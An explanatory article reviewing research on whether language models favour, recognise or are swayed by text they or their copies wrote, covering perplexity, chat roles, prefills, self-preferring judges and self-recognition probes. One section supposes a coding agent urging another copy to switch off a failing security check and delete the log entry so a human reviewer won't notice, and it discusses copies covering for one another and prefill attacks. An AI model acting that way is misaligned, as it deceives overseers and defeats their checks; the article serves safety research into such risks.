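# Do language models trust text they wrote themselves? Self-preference, self-recognition and influence between copies of one model

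## How a language model reads text, and what counts as its own

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models, and a company usually runs many copies of its model at the same time. These copies increasingly read each other's work. For example, one may review a program that another wrote, or several may divide up a task and exchange messages. Research suggests that a model predicts text that it or its copies wrote more easily than other text, tends to rate it highly, and in some settings overlooks mistakes in it. It is less clear whether copies of one model are also unusually good at persuading each other, for instance of something harmful.

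### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, but in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12 words of a German title by Einstein. The tokens so far make up the context. From the context, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the textbook's example, the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

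The system writes by sampling: it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and computes new probabilities for the next position. A setting called temperature, which divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities, controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" in the example rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, so the model almost always picks it.

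A language model reads text with the same computation it uses to write. When the context contains text that somebody else wrote, the model still computes a probability for every possible next token at each position, and a researcher can look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

### Perplexity and output entropy

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Perplexity averages the surprise over a text of N tokens and then undoes the logarithm:

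PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose someone asks two models what to do about a full disk, and one answers "Delete the old logs". Both models then read the question followed by that answer. The probabilities below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Token | Probability from the author | Probability from the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.40 |
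| old | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| logs | 0.625 | 0.20 |

The author's four probabilities multiply to 0.0625 and its average surprise is 0.69, which gives a perplexity of 2. The other model's multiply to 0.0016 and its average surprise is 1.61, which gives a perplexity of 5. *Grammar Specialization through Entropy Thresholds*, a paper on parsing, treats perplexity as a branching factor. In those terms, the author's average uncertainty was that of a choice between two equally likely tokens, and the other model's was that of a choice among five. The sentence is the same in both columns, so perplexity depends on the reader and the context as well as on the text.

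Output entropy measures something slightly different, namely how unsure the model is before it has seen the next token. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, a study of how chat models react to their own writing, use the standard formula, which sums over every token v in the vocabulary:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ ln pᵥ

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The four toy probabilities above give 1.21 nats. Four equally likely words give 1.39, and the sharpened distribution at temperature 0.1 gives about 0.20.

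When a model rereads text it sampled at temperature 1, its average surprise at the tokens equals its output entropy. Another model's average surprise at the same tokens equals that entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, which is never negative. Over many texts, then, no reader predicts a model's output better than the model itself, provided that the model has the same context it had when writing. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) presents a method for detecting machine-written text that uses a related quantity, cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another.

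A language model can find bland text from another source more predictable than its own. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. Its average surprise at its own answers is 0.67 nats, but its surprise at the answers of a model that always writes "yes" is only 0.51 nats. Low perplexity therefore suggests that a model wrote a text but doesn't prove it.

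### Turns, roles and prefills

A conversation with a chat model reaches the network as one long string. A chat template builds the string by writing, for each message, a marker, the name of a role, the content and a closing marker. According to *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025), model families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen each have their own template. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) sets out what the roles carry when the model works as an agent, that is, when it takes actions through software tools:

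- The system turn holds instructions, a persona and descriptions of the tools.
- The user turn holds input from outside, which can include observations and tool results as well as a person's words.
- The assistant turn holds the model's earlier outputs, its reasoning and the actions it chose.
- The tool turn holds structured results of tool calls.

This scheme has no role for "another AI agent", so a message from one has to arrive under an existing role, usually as a user turn or a tool result.

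The roles exist only as markers in a string, so whoever assembles the string can put any words under any marker. A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Researchers use prefills to see how a model reacts to a fixed text, and attackers use them to start a forbidden answer, hoping the model will continue it.

Some models attribute text to themselves because of the marker alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed each of 150 short neutral descriptions in an assistant, a user or a system message, so that only the header differed, and asked 25 openly available models who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 when the text was in an assistant message and at most 0.07 otherwise, although it had not necessarily written any of the texts. Seven of the 25 models distinguished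 the assistant message in their answers. Six more represented it differently inside the network but did not report it, and the other twelve did neither. Small changes to the marker can remove the effect. In the mode without written reasoning, leaving out an empty reasoning block that Qwen's template attaches to assistant messages lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10.

### One model, many instances

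Training stores what a model has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computations. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes the context and the activity inside the network, but the weights stay fixed while the model is in use. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, and thousands of instances can share the same weights.

Two instances of a model with identical contexts compute the same probabilities, and they would write the same text if both always chose the most likely token. In practice their outputs differ, partly because tokens are sampled randomly but mostly because their contexts differ. For example, one context might contain a bug report and the other an email from the legal department.

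Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a new, usually smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. This changes the weights, so it affects every instance that runs on the new weights, whereas a prompt affects only the instance that reads it.

A model judge is a language model that scores a text, or picks the better of two, in place of a person. The judge reads the text as part of its context. It shows self-preference if it scores its own output higher than the quality warrants.

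On-policy text is text that the reading model itself generated, and off-policy text comes from another model or a person. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a system's way of choosing actions.) Researchers differ in how strictly they use these terms, which affects whether text from another instance of the same model counts as on-policy. In one experiment, G. and Lindsey asked a chat model to describe haggis, then used the first words of its answer as a prefill after a vaguer request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. For all eight topics they tested this way, the model's output entropy was higher than when the same words followed the original request. The same weights had generated the words, but in the new context the model would have chosen a different food, so G. and Lindsey count such a prefill as off-policy. By that standard, much of what one instance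 writes is off-policy for other instances of the same model.

### Four positions for same-model text

Text from a model can reach an instance of that model in four positions.

| Position | Where the text sits | What reader and author share |
|---|---|---|
| Own current turn | The assistant turn still in progress | Weights and the whole context |
| Own earlier turn | A finished assistant turn further up | Weights and most of the context, though the system may have removed hidden reasoning |
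| Message from another instance | A user or tool turn | Weights, and whatever context both happen to have |
| Text labelled as its own | Anywhere, with a statement such as "you wrote this" | Possibly nothing, since the label may be false |

A prefill can imitate either of the model's own turns. Text in the other positions can also carry a label, as when an orchestrating program forwards a message and adds that it comes from "another copy of you".

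Moving a text from one position to another changes the role marker, how much of the author's context the model reading it can see, and whether that model is continuing the text or assessing it. Any of these changes might produce an effect that looks like the model trusting its own writing.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and then rate how correct the patches were, with the same patches placed at different positions in the conversation. When the patch appeared in a user turn of a fresh context, the ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 (1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance). The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same turn in which it wrote it, and to 0.92 when it did so one turn later, mostly because the models rated bad patches too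 highly. In a related test with insecure patches, the team kept the patch in the user turn and varied only the stated author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody.

Models appear lenient toward their own work when it sits in their earlier turns, but not when it is only labelled as theirs. They judged best in the fresh-context condition, which is the closest of these to receiving a message from another instance. That is mildly reassuring about copies reviewing each other's code, but it is little evidence about persuasion, since the patches came without anyone arguing for them.

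A model's own text can remain easy for it to predict even when it arrives as someone else's message, whereas the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured seems largely limited to the assistant turn. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct its own answers and those of four other models to the same 20 questions, formatted as an assistant turn, as a user turn, or with no template. Its output entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant turn. This pattern depends on the model's training. In OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released checkpoints from successive training stages, the version that had only had supervised fine-tuning had lower entropy on its own text only in the assistant turn. In the other two formats, its entropy was *higher* on its own text than on other models' text. After further training on pairs of preferred and rejected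 responses, the model had lower entropy on its own text in all three formats. The two teams used different models and measures, so the contrast between their results is only suggestive.

### The question of influence between copies

Suppose two coding agents, both instances of the same model, are working on one software project. The release is late and a security check keeps failing. One agent sends the other a plan to switch the check off, ship, and remove the entry from the log so that the human reviewer won't notice. It gives reasonably good reasons. The second agent can carry out the plan, refuse, or tell a person. Is it more likely to go along with a plan from its own model than with the same plan from another, equally capable writer?

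The second agent's compliance would not by itself show that sharing a model with the first made it more receptive. The plan may be so well argued that any model would have accepted it, or the second agent may defer to any colleague who sounds confident. The same-model effect is the influence that remains after accounting for the author's skill and the reader's general susceptibility. Both instances may also tend to put deadlines ahead of checks, and the second may have cut the same corner even without a message. That would be a serious problem, but cutting off communication between the agents would not fix it, because it comes from their shared inclinations.

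The question matters partly because some AI safety researchers worry that copies of a capable model might deliberately cover for one another. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model's leniency towards its own actions can have similar consequences even when the model is very unlikely to be scheming. If copies do have extra influence on one another, that might not require intent either.

But the harmful case may well differ from the ordinary one. G. and Lindsey used questions such as "How do vaccines work?", which every instance of a model would answer in much the same way. Most chat models would seldom write a plan to disable a security check unprompted. If the first agent wrote one, the likely cause is something in its context, perhaps an unusual system prompt or a document that someone had planted there. The second agent has not seen that cause, so the plan may be high-perplexity text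 for it despite the shared weights. In that case, familiarity would do little to make the second agent trust the plan, and the agents' shared training might even make it quicker to refuse.

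## Why model judges favour their own output

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early test of language models as judges, found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The team also compared six models' win rates under model judges and human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, and there was little data, so the team could not tell whether any judge was biased towards its own answers. A controlled test would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which they considered hard to do.

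The verdicts of judges from that generation also depended heavily on the order of the answers. When the team swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. Later experiments usually show each pair in both orders or randomise the order.

In most of the experiments below, the judge reads the texts in a fresh context and is not told who wrote them. Of the four positions, this setup is closest to a message from another instance.

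### Comparing the judge with people

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model compared with a much weaker one may deserve to win every time. The rate at which a judge picks its own answers is therefore weak evidence of bias unless we know how good the answers were.

The simplest remedy is to ask people, and to take the difference between two win rates as the estimate of bias:

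bias = (model's win rate when it judges) − (model's win rate when people judge)

The 10% and 25% from Zheng and colleagues are estimates of this sort. The subtraction removes the effect of whatever quality people notice, but it leaves in every other difference between the judge and people. If GPT-4 rates long, tidy answers higher than people do and also tends to write them, it will appear to favour itself even if it would rate the same answer from Claude just as highly.

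The comparison can also reveal a preference for one developer's models. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo, the benchmark's judge, ranked GPT models slightly higher than people did and Claude models lower. Adding Gemini-1.5-Pro as a second judge reduced the gap.

### Questions with a right answer

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers instead of human opinion: 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU, and a set of programming exercises with automatic tests. Eleven models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals and could declare a tie.

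The more accurate a model was on a task, the more often it chose its own answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. But the more accurate models were also better judges (0.71 to 0.90). To separate the two, the team took only the questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, and computed two ratios:

legitimate ratio = (chose its own answer, which was right) / (chose its own answer)

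harmful propensity = (chose its own answer, which was wrong) / (its own answer was wrong)

They calculated both for each rival and averaged over the seven.

In a hypothetical set of 100 such questions, the judge's own answer is right on 80 and the rival's on 20. If the judge chooses its own answer on 78 of the 80 and 15 of the 20, its legitimate ratio is 78/93, or 84%, and its harmful propensity is 15/20, or 75%. A judge that always chose its own answer, without reading either, would have a legitimate ratio of 80%. A high legitimate ratio therefore partly reflects how often the judge's own answers are right.

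Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge, fits this pattern. When it chose its own answer on the mathematics problems, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The 86% figure probably rests on few cases, since the model seldom erred where a rival succeeded. It chose its own wrong answer every time against five of the seven rivals, and about half the time against the other two.

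The results also depended heavily on which model wrote the competing answer. On the factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a right one from the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B every time, but over a right one from GPT-4o only 21% of the time. A fixed bonus for its own text would not produce such a gap by itself, so the competing answer must also have affected the verdict.

The harmful cases may not require a preference for one's own text. A model that gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one still doesn't know it when judging, and might well choose the same wrong answer if another model had written it. Chen and colleagues could not check this, because on these questions the wrong answer always came from the judge. Either way, an instance of the same model would be a poor choice for catching such a mistake.

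In those tests the judge gave a single-token verdict without reasoning first. Harmful propensity fell when judges could reason before answering. On the mathematics problems, it fell from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B, and to 35% for a version DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The effect was weaker on the factual questions, where Llama-3.1-8B went from 48% to 41% and its long-reasoning counterpart reached 40%. That makes sense if part of the problem is missing knowledge, since reasoning can expose an algebra mistake more easily than it can supply a fact.

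### A regression with a term for the judge's own text

Most of what judges grade has no answer key. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore went back to human ratings, but they used them in a regression instead of subtracting them. A judge may be more lenient than people, or follow their ratings only loosely, without favouring itself. Their model gives each of these tendencies its own term:

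judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ·S + γⱼ·[own] + λ·[same family] + η + error

S is the average human score for the answer, α is a common starting point and η is an adjustment for the criterion. For judge j, δⱼ is leniency and βⱼ measures how closely the judge follows the human scores. The bracket [own] equals 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ is the self-bias. The bracket [same family] equals 1 only if another model from the judge's family wrote the answer, such as Claude 3 Sonnet when Claude 3.5 Sonnet is judging, so λ measures family bias separately from self-bias.

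In the paper's example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. Without the human scores, the same bias could go unnoticed in a judge whose answers were worse than average, because it would make up for their lower quality.

Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and then rated all 5,364 answers on six criteria, including completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people also rated each answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

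The effects were small in absolute terms. Average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The self-bias was comparable to the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is large enough to change which of the two ranks first.

The main findings held when the team controlled for length, changed the form of the regression, or replaced the human scores with scores from models outside the judge's family. Removing the two weakest models shrank the estimates slightly. The method's weak point is that it treats human ratings as the true quality. The three raters' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28, although that measure is unreliable when nearly all scores are high, and all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. If strong models write answers that are better in ways the raters miss, the regression will count some of that quality as self-bias,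 as Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge. This could explain part of the pattern, since the bias appeared in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not in the older Claude models.

### Judges that screen résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied self-preference in hiring in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of ordinary length. The same model then saw only its own summary and the person's, and picked the stronger.

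Their basic measure is the probability that the judge picks its own text minus the probability that it picks the other text. Eight of the nine models scored between 26% and 98%. The team then controlled for quality with a regression on writing features such as length, tone, sentence structure and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The five largest models still scored between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o's score of 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91 times out of 100 when the measured features were equal.

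Features like these can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the team also hired 18 people to compare pairs without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries over the human-written ones, even where the people thought the human-written one was better. This is fairly good evidence of a bias against human writing, although each comparison had only three annotators, who rated 30 pairs each.

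The results varied much more when models compared their own text with another model's. The table gives the basic measure, before any adjustment for quality. A positive number means the judge favoured its own summary.

| Judge | Against DeepSeek-V3 | Against GPT-4o | Against Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | +28 | +69 |
| GPT-4o | −39 | – | +45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −6.7 | +1.6 | – |

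All three judges preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries, and GPT-4o preferred them to its own by a wider margin than DeepSeek-V3 did. In the other two pairings, each judge favoured its own summaries more than the other judge did. After the regression controls, DeepSeek-V3 still modestly preferred its own text, by 15.5% against Llama and 12% against GPT-4o. GPT-4o showed no strong preference for its own text against Llama's and still favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own. When human comparisons were the standard, none of the preferences was statistically significant. The estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was 13%, with an interval from −22% to 47%, so that check could not have detected a moderate bias.

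Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates appeared twice in a pool of ten, once with their own summary and once with one written by the judge, and the judge picked four for interview. An unbiased judge would pick two with each kind of summary on average. The versions with the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

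The paper presents this as an advantage for applicants who use the same model as the employer. But the judge had written every AI summary in the pool, so the simulation cannot show whether an applicant who used a different model would have done worse. One of the proposed remedies has the same problem. When the team told judges not to consider whether a résumé came from a human or an AI, the bias against human text fell from 79% to 30% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. They take this as a sign that the judges were recognising their own writing, but the instruction did not distinguish the judge's own writing from other AI writing.

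### A taste for AI text or for one's own

A model judge that picks its own text over a person's may favour AI writing in general or its own writing in particular. Telling these apart requires an experiment in which several models judge each other's text as well as their own.

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had five models write descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same models then chose between each description and one that a person had written. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Laurito and colleagues worry that AI systems with a say in purchases or funding could discriminate against people.

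Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to look for an own-model preference. With five writers and five judges, each kind of text yields a five-by-five grid of choice rates. He splits every cell into parts:

y = μ + (writer's effect) + (judge's effect) + γ·[writer = judge] + error

The writer's effect is how well a model's text does with every judge, and the judge's effect is how much that judge likes AI text from any source. The own-model premium γ is what remains on the diagonal, where a model judges its own text, after accounting for these two effects. In a full grid, it equals the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the others.

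| Text | Judge's own model | Other models | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 |

To test whether such a premium could arise by chance, Żatuchin recalculated it under all 120 ways of matching judges to writers. None of the three premiums was significant at the 5% level, though the one for films came close (p = 0.07). Pooled over the three kinds of text, the premium was 0.019, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.046. The judge that most favoured a writer's text was the writer's own model in only 4 of 15 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. The pooled test would have detected a premium of 0.05 about 97% of the time, so an effect that large is unlikely in these data, but a smaller one is possible.

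Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he notes that his business has a stake in the answer. But his figures come from public data, so anyone can recompute them. The greater limitation is that the five models date from 2023 and 2024 and the texts were short descriptions.

Together with the hiring study, this is evidence that model judges strongly prefer AI writing to human writing, but at most weakly prefer their own model's writing to that of other models. In both cases, the judges largely agreed on whose text was best.

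One dataset seems to show the opposite. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave four models a question with two background passages, one from a search and one written by a model. Żatuchin applied his method to their results and found a premium of 0.148 for passages written by the model answering the question, although with four models the test has little power. A model puts its own beliefs about the answer into a passage it writes, so when it later relies on that passage, it may be agreeing with the content rather than responding to the authorship. Passages from a sibling model had about the same advantage.

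### Measurements from 2026

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses medical questions and a measure called Answer Rank Bias, which compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank a panel of outside judges gives it. Every judge in the main test ranked its own answers more favourably than the panel did, even after the analysis allowed for order and generous scoring. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%.

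Żatuchin cites two other 2026 studies of family effects that exclude the judge's scores for its own output. One found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for text from the judge's family, and the other found 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Google's Gemma models. If the same holds for messages between agents, an agent would modestly favour another instance of its own model over a model from another family, and would favour a sibling model nearly as much. Having a newer or smaller model from the same developer check the work, a common safeguard, would then remove little of the bias.

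Other studies do not find that judges consistently favour their own output. In one described in Żatuchin's survey, 20 judges compared pairs of equal quality, and eight favoured their own output while nine favoured the other model's. Another used a program to check which answers followed the instructions and found no self-preference in four mid-tier models, though it could not rule out effects below 13 points. The survey also reports that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found that only about half of the previously reported cases remained after a comparison with the judge's own voting pattern. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the model, the task and the method, and an average across judges may hide opposite effects.

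Detailed grading instructions don't reliably prevent self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found it among judges that graded against a written rubric, and it grew with the length of the answer on both medical and programming tasks. In some cases it persisted among texts that were about equally predictable to the judge, which is relevant to the theory that low perplexity is the cause. In the medical study, removing the rubric did not weaken the effect.

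Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that a label alone, marking a text as the judge's own, could shift the text's score. They also found that judges' preference for their own unlabelled text disappeared on three of four criteria after controlling for quality and each judge's severity.

Few of these results concern recent models. One exception is *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that read images as well as text. All of them favoured their own output to some degree, but the size of the bias varied a good deal. It was relatively weak in GPT-4o and relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model. In one example, Gemini gave its own image caption a perfect 1.000, while most of the other judges scored that caption below their own average scores.

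## Whether models can recognise their own text

A model acting as a judge may favour its own writing because it can tell that writing from other text and treats it better for being its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) looked for both the ability and the preference in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model. All three models are now several generations old, but much of the later work responds to this paper.

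### Recognition and preference in news summaries

The team took 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries, and had the three models summarise the same articles. They then showed a model two summaries of one article and asked which one it had written and, in a separate prompt, which was better. They also showed summaries one at a time and asked the model either whether it had written the summary or how it rated the quality from one to five. The summaries appeared in the prompt without an author's name, so the setup is closest to a message from another instance.

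Shown two summaries, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the other two models. Reversing the order of the summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%, so the researchers averaged each model's confidence over both orders.

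The models were much worse at recognising their own summaries when shown one at a time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 claimed most texts, whoever had written them, while GPT-4 claimed almost none. GPT-4's average confidence that it was the author was 0.04 for its own summaries, 0.01 for people's and 0.20 for Llama 2's. Panickssery and colleagues describe GPT-4 as the only model that could tell authors apart in this format, but it was more confident on average that it had written Llama 2's summaries than its own.

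The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries, and both reached more than 90% accuracy. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. Training on one dataset carried over to the other.

The influence could also run the other way: a model might identify its summaries by noticing that they are better, and then its preference would be deserved. To check this, the team had models compare summaries by the fine-tuned versions with summaries by the originals, leaving out runs in which training had damaged the writing. The new summaries received an average preference score of 0.46, where 0.5 means indifference. Training had not improved the summaries, so their quality cannot explain the stronger preference. But the models may still have answered the authorship question by picking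 whichever summary seemed better.

Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing summaries by length, vowel count or readability. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. The researchers take this as a sign that the fine-tuning procedure had not distorted the result, but we would also expect it if training a model to choose between two summaries, on almost any grounds, shifts its answers to other questions about the same pair.

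Panickssery and colleagues also labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. With the labels swapped on XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary that carried their own name, although they had written the other one. The labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 did not respond to them. The researchers do not claim to have proved that recognition causes preference. They suggest paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognises it, and checking whether the preference disappears.

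### Claiming the best answer

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) tested models with security questions, like those a bank uses to check a customer's identity. Ten models wrote questions intended to help them recognise their own answers later. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and the team removed answers that revealed a model's name. Each model then tried to pick out its own answer from two, three or five unlabelled candidates.

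Percentages from sets of different sizes are hard to compare, so the team assumed that a model gives each candidate a score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score for its own answer comes from one with mean X. With two candidates this gives

accuracy = Φ(X/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If X is 0, the model is guessing. If X is 1, it finds its own answer 76% of the time among two candidates but only about 49% of the time among five. A lower percentage in a larger set can therefore reflect the same ability.

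Some models beat chance, but others scored well below it, which wouldn't happen if they were guessing. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude 3 Opus's only 30% of the time. The models largely agreed on whose answers to claim, and except for GPT-4, the ranking resembled public leaderboards. The pattern hardly changed when Davidson and colleagues asked models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. The team concludes that the models were picking the answer they thought best. On a few questions, particular models identified their own answers more than 90% of the time, often because of a telltale opening phrase, refusal or layout.

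### One author among ten

In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then answered two questions about each of the 2,000 texts: whether it had written the text, and which of the ten models had.

Only one text in ten was the model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. Average accuracy was lower than that, at 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, but a model can score below 90% and still have some ability to recognise its own text. For example, a model that says "yes" to 40% of its own texts and 20% of the others would score 60% on a balanced set. With one own text in ten, its accuracy would be 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 76%, which is worse than never saying "yes".

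Hidden ability is less likely in the other task, where the models named the right author between 10% and 11% of the time and guessing would give 10%. They attributed 94% of the short texts and 98% of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40%. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-5's written reasoning suggests why. In one case it leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty seemed unwise, and in another it ruled out "gpt-5" because it believed that model was not yet released. A model that reasons this way may fail to name itself even if something about the text is familiar to it.

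### Why the results disagree

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) varied the test format in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* to find out why earlier studies disagreed. They used up to 21 models and four kinds of text: summaries, open-ended conversation, answers to safety questions and code. The models saw texts in pairs or one at a time, either in a user turn or as their own earlier turns. For single texts, the team weighted a model's own texts and other texts equally, so answering "no" every time scored 50%.

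Typical accuracy was higher for pairs than for single texts, and higher for user turns than for assistant turns. It also depended on the rival model's general ability, measured by its Elo score, a rating that the Arena leaderboard computes from people's votes between answers. Models were nearly always right against much weaker writers and did worse than chance against stronger ones. In pairs, models largely claimed the texts they rated as better, with an R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the kind of text (1 would be a perfect match).

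The table shows how much accuracy rose with a model's Elo advantage over its rival, and how many models the fitted line puts above chance against a rival of equal Elo. The scale for the single-text slopes is half as large as the scale for the pair slopes.

| Text placed in | Shown | Rise in accuracy per 100 Elo points | Above chance against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turn | In pairs | 15 points | 21 of 23 |
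| User turn | Singly | 6 points | 19 of 23 |
| Assistant turn | In pairs | 9 points | 12 of 12 |
| Assistant turn | Singly | 5 points | 8 of 12 |

This explains much of the conflict between the earlier studies. A strong model tested against weak rivals will seem to recognise its own text, while a weak model tested against strong rivals will seem to deny having written its own. But the Elo gap explains only a quarter to a third of the variation in accuracy, and most models could still recognise their own text to some degree against equally strong rivals. It is unclear what they relied on, because St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length or correctness. When models judged single texts placed in assistant turns, their accuracy was within five points of chance.

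Models' tendency to claim good text as their own could cause problems for trusted editing, a safety technique in which a weaker model that developers trust rewrites parts of a stronger model's output. St. Amand and colleagues point out that the stronger model might notice the edits simply because they are worse than its own work.

### Signals inside the network

Yes-or-no answers may understate what a model registers about a text, so Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, examined both the answers and the network's internal activity. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the summary experiments.) At first, the small Llama 3 chat model could tell its own text from both human text and that of other models, but its texts tended to be longer and it was using length as a clue. After the researchers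 trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still tell its own text from a person's, but mostly not from another model's.

When shown one text at a time, the chat model distinguished its own writing from people's with 52% to 66% accuracy, depending on the dataset. The base model, which had no chat training, stayed at about 50%. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned about its own style during that training. It did not seem to rely on perplexity, which was only weakly related to its answers and in most cases would have been more accurate.

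They then took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly. For each pair they subtracted the network's activity on the human text from its activity on the model's own, and averaged the differences. This gave them a direction in the network's activity that they could add or subtract while the model was running. Adding it in the middle layers made the model claim practically any text as its own, and subtracting it made the model disown practically any text. This worked even when they changed the activity only on the text being read, not on the answer. The direction thus controls whether the model claims authorship, but doesn't make the claim more accurate.

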